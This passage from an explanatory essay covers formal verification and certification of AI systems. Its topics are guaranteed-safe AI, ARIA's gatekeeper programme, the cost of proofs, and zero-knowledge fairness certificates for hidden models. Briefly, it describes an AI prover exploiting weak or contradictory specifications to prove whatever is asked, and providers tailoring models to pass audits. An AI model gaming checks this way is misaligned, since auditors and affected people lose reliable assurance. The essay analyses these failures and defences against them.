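Some of the reasons have nothing to do with computation. A tiny failure rate can still produce many failures when people use a system millions of times. Certifying each system in a group also doesn't certify the group. Großmann cites an experiment with models that their developer had trained to follow a set of ethical principles. Organisations of several such agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria.

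Großmann argues that a regulator could not solve this problem by writing a specification for the whole group, because the problem returns when the group interacts with people and institutions, which also change in response to it. The paper therefore recommends continuous monitoring and repeated reassessment of how people use AI. This argument against relying only on certificates would be just as strong if verification were easy.

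### Guaranteed safe AI

A developer who wants a certificate doesn't need a verifier that works for every aligned system. It is enough to build one useful system that the verifier can approve. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a research programme on this basis. A guaranteed safe system, in their sense, has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings
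- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which provides a proof or a bound on the probability of a violation, relative to the world model.

The proposal requires a sound verifier but not a complete one, so the trilemma doesn't rule it out. Nobody needs to understand how the AI works internally, as long as the verifier can establish that the system or its output meets the specification.

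Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide the assurance needed to certify an AI system, partly because test conditions may differ from actual use. Cryptographic results also show that detecting some hidden behaviours is infeasible for any efficient examiner. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for people to read and check). Only the top three levels give strong guarantees. The lowest of these, level 8, includes automated testing that can quantify, after a finite time, how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not yet covered.

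Two of their examples show how much the difficulty varies. For an AI that translates programs from C to Rust, the specification is that the new program behaves like the original and lacks certain security flaws. The world model consists of the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. For a household robot, the specification requires, among other things, that no human comes to harm. The world model they sketch covers home layouts, the tasks and the robot's own constraints, but it would also have to cover the people who live there.

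### Objections to the world model

One objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately. The first of three replies from Dalrymple and colleagues is that a model can include uncertainty about its own accuracy. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for *n* steps in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. With an *ε* of 0.001, the guaranteed probability over 1,000 steps is only about 37 per cent. Raising it to 99 per cent requires justifying an *ε* of about 0.00001.

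The second reply is that an AI system could pose a serious danger only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is less convincing, because such a system needs to predict only what matters for its own plan, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything relevant that the system might do. The accurate model might also exist only inside the AI, in a form that nobody can audit. Finally, a system can cause harm by accident without predicting anything well.

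Their third reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, and explicit assumptions help an auditor know what to examine. But Großmann objects that a sufficiently accurate world model is itself a strong assumption when the environment is open and changing. Even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough, because, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

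People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of things a person might do and proving safety for all of them, which avoids predicting anyone's choice. But the set is hard to choose. If it includes a user who uses any advice to cause harm, no useful chatbot will pass, and if it leaves that user out, the proof doesn't cover them.

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice has since narrowed its aims. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 under Dalrymple's direction. The programme aimed to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks it against a specification. ARIA later cancelled the part that would have trained specialised AI for this work. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that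 general-purpose models were improving so quickly that they would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, Ammann reports that the £18 million intended for that part went to tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme is due to end in late 2027 and now focuses first on cybersecurity. One of Dalrymple's proposed demonstrations is a formally verified firewall to protect infrastructure such as power grids.

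This is much more tractable than certifying a general AI system, because the verifier has to check only the software and proof that the AI writes. It also has a precedent in an earlier American defence programme, where formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, including on a crewed helicopter. Ammann expects that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to examine carefully.

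## Finding a proof, checking it, and keeping the program secret

Finding a proof can take years of work, but a computer can check the finished proof by following it line by line. The lending program that approves anyone with income − 2 × debt ≥ 10 shows the difference on a small scale. To prove that it never approves an applicant whose debt exceeds their income, somebody has to show that these three conditions can't all hold:

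- income − 2 × debt − 10 ≥ 0
- debt − income > 0
- debt ≥ 0

If the conditions all held, their left-hand sides would add up to more than 0, but they add up to −10. The whole proof is the instruction to add each condition once. With thousands of conditions, the prover has to solve a large system of inequalities to find how many times to count each one, but the checker still only multiplies and adds.

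Checking a proof is fast relative to its length, but the proof can be enormous. A proof about a ReLU network may need a separate list of multipliers for each on-off pattern of the network's units, and the checker has to read every list.

### Asking the maker for the proof

The maker of a program can usually prove things about it most easily, because the maker knows why it should work and can rewrite any part that is hard to verify. Englert and colleagues therefore recommend that an authority approve each type of intelligent machine, as authorities already do for motor vehicles. The producer would have to submit a specification, the software, and a proof in a system such as Coq or Isabelle that the software meets the specification. Their undecidability theorem does not rule this out, because the authority never has to judge an arbitrary program. It runs a proof checker and rejects any machine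 submitted without a valid proof.

A producer might choose a specification because it is easy to prove, so the authority would have to write the specification or at least approve it. Englert and colleagues also want machines to keep tamper-proof logs, so that after a malfunction investigators can reconstruct what happened. They would prefer that nobody develop autonomous weapons.

Abramson and Pike (2011), in *When Formal Systems Kill*, urge ethicists to consider whether developers have a moral duty to supply proofs. They argue that software differs from other products in two ways. First, engineers can build a wing to bear one and a half times the expected load, but software has no comparable safety margin, since changing a single bit can make a program do the opposite of what it did before. Second, no test can show that a wing will meet its specification in every case, but a program is a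 formal object, so a proof can establish that it does so for every input, given assumptions about its environment.

Abramson and Pike describe a dilemma rather than concluding that developers must always use proofs. If proof is a best practice, an engineer who omits it is negligent or incompetent. But if proof is too difficult or slow for ordinary engineers, it can't be a best practice. Specialists had expected for more than twenty years that lawsuits would settle the matter, but none had. The main pressure to use proofs had been economic, as when a flaw in Intel's Pentium chip cost the company about half a billion dollars in 1994.

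The second half of the dilemma depends on the resources a proof requires, so the answer can differ between programs and change over time. A fully automated tool proved that religion has no influence on the German wage tax, and a developer who could run such a tool has little excuse for not doing so.

Abramson and Pike also argue that developers should publish their proofs. Pike examined the formal files behind a published verification of a class of distributed protocols and found that three of its four basic assumptions were inconsistent. Any statement follows from inconsistent assumptions, so a proof checker would have accepted the proofs. Dozens of papers had cited the work without anyone noticing the error. Pike could find and correct it only because the files were public.

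### The price of a proof

The best-known measure of the work needed to prove a program correct by hand comes from seL4, an operating-system kernel, the part that controls the rest of the system. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) reported a proof that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code meet their specification. The proof took about 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of code, and about 20 person-years, compared with 2.2 for designing and writing the kernel. Roughly nine of the 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse, but at the full rate, a proof for a million-line program would take about 2,300 person-years. The proof also assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a small amount of assembly code worked correctly.

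AI has since made proofs much easier to find. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Williams describes is 17 million lines long, 85 times the length of the seL4 proof, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the day after Alpöge announced it. No team of people could have written a proof that long by hand in a reasonable time.

Progress on software has also been fast. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could write programs from formal specifications and prove that the programs comply. Of its 12,504 specifications, the models succeeded on 82 per cent of those in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. Dafny and Verus pass much of the reasoning to an automatic solver, which probably explains part of the difference. When the Dafny program already existed and only the proof was missing, the success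 rate had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in about a year. Most of these programs are far smaller than an operating-system kernel, but models have improved considerably since these tests.

Cheaper proofs weaken the excuse in Abramson and Pike's dilemma, but the theoretical limits remain. An AI system that searches for proofs is itself an algorithm, so it can't correctly judge every program. If P ≠ NP, it can't verify every ReLU network in polynomial time. It also can't prove a statement that has no proof in the formal system it uses.

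Errors in the specification also remain, and easy proof search may make them more dangerous. A person who works on a proof for months has many chances to notice that the specification is too weak. An AI system that is rewarded for any proof the checker accepts has no reason to stop when the specification is too weak. If the assumptions contradict each other, as in the protocols that Pike examined, the system may find the contradiction and use it to prove whatever the customer asked for.

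### Proving something about a secret model

A lender may refuse to hand over its model because competitors could copy it or because the model reveals something about the people in its training data. An ordinary proof doesn't help, since the inequalities in a proof about a neural network contain its weights. A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier confirm that a statement is true without learning anything else.

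In a classic example, a prover has coloured a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match, and wants to convince a verifier of this without revealing the colouring.

1. The prover swaps the three colours at random, so that every red country might become blue, and seals each country's new colour in an envelope.
2. The verifier picks a border, and the prover opens the envelopes of the two countries on either side.
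3. If the colours match, the verifier rejects the claim. If not, they start again with a new random swap.

In each round, the verifier sees only two different colours chosen at random, which reveals nothing about the original colouring. If the map has 100 borders and the prover is cheating, at least one border is wrong, so each round has at least a 1 per cent chance of detecting the cheating. The chance that the prover gets through 1,000 rounds undetected is at most about 1 in 23,000.

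Map colouring with three colours is NP-complete, so the same method works for any statement that has short evidence a computer can check. For a hidden model, the evidence is the weights and a proof that they have the required property. The lender can therefore, in principle, prove anything without revealing the model that it could prove openly with a reasonably short proof. Practical systems replace the envelopes with algebra and usually compress the exchange into a single message that anyone can check.

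A commitment is the digital version of a sealed envelope. It is a string that reveals nothing about its contents, and the prover can't later open it to show different contents. A lender that publishes a commitment to its model's weights can attach a zero-knowledge proof to each decision, showing that the committed model made it. This prevents the lender from showing the auditor a fair model and using another one on customers.

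Zero-knowledge proofs hide the model and the evidence but not the statement being proved. Outsiders can therefore still look for mistakes in the specification, as Pike did, if the lender publishes all the assumptions.

### What the fairness certificates cover

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that gives each customer a personal certificate. The certificate is a distance ε, which should mean that anyone whose other features are within ε of the customer's gets the same decision, whatever their protected attributes. A ReLU network divides the possible inputs into regions and is linear within each one. FairProof starts in the customer's region and searches outwards until it reaches a boundary where the decision changes. It repeats this for each value of the protected attributes and reports the smallest distance as ε.

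Proving exact distances would take a lot of computation, so the system proves a lower bound that needs only simple arithmetic. On the German credit data, generating a certificate took 1.17 minutes on average. The proof was 43.5 kilobytes, and a customer could check it in seconds. However, the networks had at most ten hidden units, and preparation time grows exponentially with the number of hidden units.

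The main algorithm, as printed, also fails to check that every version of the customer gets the same decision. It measures only how far each version is from a change of decision. A network that approved every woman and rejected every man, both by a wide margin, would therefore receive an excellent certificate. Setting ε to 0 whenever the decisions differ would fix this. A zero-knowledge proof can't expose this kind of omission, because it establishes only that the provider ran the algorithm correctly.

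Confidential-PROFITT, a 2022 system, certifies group fairness for decision trees. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts. A special learning algorithm limits unfairness while it builds the tree. The provider then commits to the tree and the training data, and proves that the training records' paths through the tree satisfy limits on group parity or equalized odds. The certificate is therefore about the provider's own training data.

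OATH (2024) also certifies group fairness but works with any type of model. The provider first proves to an auditor that the model is fair on a calibration dataset. Once the model is in use, the auditor collects commitments to customers' queries and the model's answers, and can later demand a proof that those answers were fair and came from the certified model. The system assumes that the provider, the customers and the auditor don't collude.

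Such checks are slow because every decision needs its own zero-knowledge proof. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that OATH reduces the number of these proofs from a million to 7,600 by checking a sample. It still estimates that OATH would need 343,000 seconds, or about four days, for an image-recognition network with 62,000 parameters. The paper presents a competing method and did not measure this time.

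FairZK avoids running the model at all. It calculates a fairness score from the weights and two kinds of population statistics, namely how much each feature's average differs between the groups, and how far any individual can be from their own group's average. For logistic regression with weights *w*ᵢ, the score is

¼ × |Σ *w*ᵢ*δ*ᵢ| + ½ × Σ |*w*ᵢ|*Δ*ᵢ,

where *δ*ᵢ is the difference between the groups' averages for feature *i*, and *Δ*ᵢ is the largest distance from a group's average. The score is an upper bound on the difference between the groups' average outputs. The factor ¼ is the steepest slope of the sigmoid function.

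Suppose income is the only feature and has a weight of 4, the groups' average incomes differ by 0.1, and everyone's income is within 0.5 of their group's average. The first term is 0.1 and the second is 1, so the score is 1.1. The outputs lie between 0 and 1, so the groups' average outputs can't differ by more than 1 anyway, and a bound of 1.1 adds no information.

The same problem affects every model that Zhang and colleagues tested for fairness. For one neural network trained on the German data, the actual difference was 0.087 and the score was about 2,022. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the scores exceed 1 and suggest using them to compare models of the same design. Within each dataset and model type, the fairer of two models had the lower score, but the scores may not show how much fairer it was. For two of the Adult networks, the actual differences were 0.095 and 0.007, while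 the scores were 57 and 55.

FairZK is still fast, producing a proof for a network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds on one core of a laptop. The score for a neural network depends on properties of its weight matrices that are slow to compute. FairZK saves time partly by having the provider compute them outside the zero-knowledge proof and prove only that the results are correct, since checking them is much faster than computing them.

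### Certificates for larger networks

*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, August 2026) presents PANDA, a system that uses the same idea to certify that a network is robust around one given input. FairProof's certificates also rely on robustness, so PANDA's method can support certificates of individual fairness.

PANDA encloses each unit's activation function between two straight lines and uses these to bound the network's output. Finding good lines takes a search, which the provider does outside the zero-knowledge proof. Checking them is easy, even though they must hold for infinitely many values, because a line stays above an S-shaped curve throughout an interval if it does so at the two ends and at the two points where the curve is as steep as the line.

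The largest networks had 2.9 million parameters and recognised handwritten digits. Proofs took 226 to 334 seconds, depending on the activation function, and checking took 10 to 14 seconds. Without secrecy, the same bounds take less than half a second to compute, so hiding the model makes the work at least 500 times slower. On a small FairProof network trained on the Adult data, PANDA took 35 seconds, about half as long as FairProof, though FairProof's proofs are smaller and quicker to check.

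| System | What the certificate is about | Network | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof | Decisions near one customer | About 100 parameters | 1.2 minutes |
| OATH | Group rates in a dataset | 62,000 parameters | 4 days (estimate) |
| FairZK | A fairness score for the model | 47 million parameters | 5.7 minutes |
| PANDA | Decisions near one input | 2.9 million parameters | 3.8 to 5.6 minutes |

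PANDA's figures come from an implementation that uses simpler versions of its components, which don't hide the model. Zhong and colleagues estimate that the full versions would take longer by a small constant factor. The proof is about a rounded copy of the network, and only experiments support applying it to the original. The method is also incomplete, meaning it can fail to prove a property that holds.

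### When the provider knows the test

A cryptographically valid certificate can still mislead the auditor. Luck and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Confidential-PROFITT or OATH, point out that a proof about the records in an audit dataset shows only how the model treats those records. If the provider chooses the records, or sees them before committing to a model, it can prepare a model that behaves well on them and quite differently on other people's records.

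In their experiments, some decision trees passed an audit that required 99 per cent accuracy but were less than 30 per cent accurate on new records from the same population. Others had almost no difference between the sexes on the audit data but almost the largest possible difference on other people. A proof that the provider trained the model honestly doesn't help, because the provider also controls the training data. Standard statistical tests that compare the training data with the audit data didn't reliably detect the manipulation either.

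Luck and colleagues examined nine certification systems and found six at least partly vulnerable. Confidential-PROFITT is vulnerable because it relies on the provider to commit to its real training data. OATH's first stage is vulnerable if the provider supplies the calibration data, but its later checks use customers' actual queries. FairProof uses no reference dataset, so it is not vulnerable, but it also gives no assurance before the model is in use. FairZK was not among the nine, but a similar concern applies when the provider calculates the population statistics from a private dataset.

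The main remedy is to change the order of events:

1. The provider commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws a fresh random sample of records from the relevant population.
3. The provider proves in zero knowledge that the committed model passes on that sample.

The provider can no longer adapt the model to the test, so the auditor can use the result to draw conclusions about the whole population. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most 5 per cent, draws 10,000 records, and accepts the model if it is wrong on at most 7 per cent of them. By Hoeffding's inequality, a model that meets the 5 per cent target passes with more than 99.9 per cent probability, and one with an error rate above 9 per cent fails with more than 99.9 per cent probability. A similar calculation works for group parity. This is a statistical guarantee like VeriFair's, but for a model the auditor can't see or run.

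The auditor must also limit the number of attempts. A provider with a bad model might have almost an even chance of passing once if it could try 1,000 times. Because the provider usually sees the records during the audit, the auditor can't use them again. Luck and colleagues suggest collecting new data for each audit, using further cryptography to keep the records hidden, or auditing continuously with customers' queries.

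This remedy doesn't work for claims about how the provider trained the model, such as a promise to protect the privacy of people in the training data, because the provider has to choose that data. Each person could digitally sign their own record, so that the provider can't secretly duplicate records to weaken someone's protection. Luck and colleagues leave an efficient version of this method to future work.
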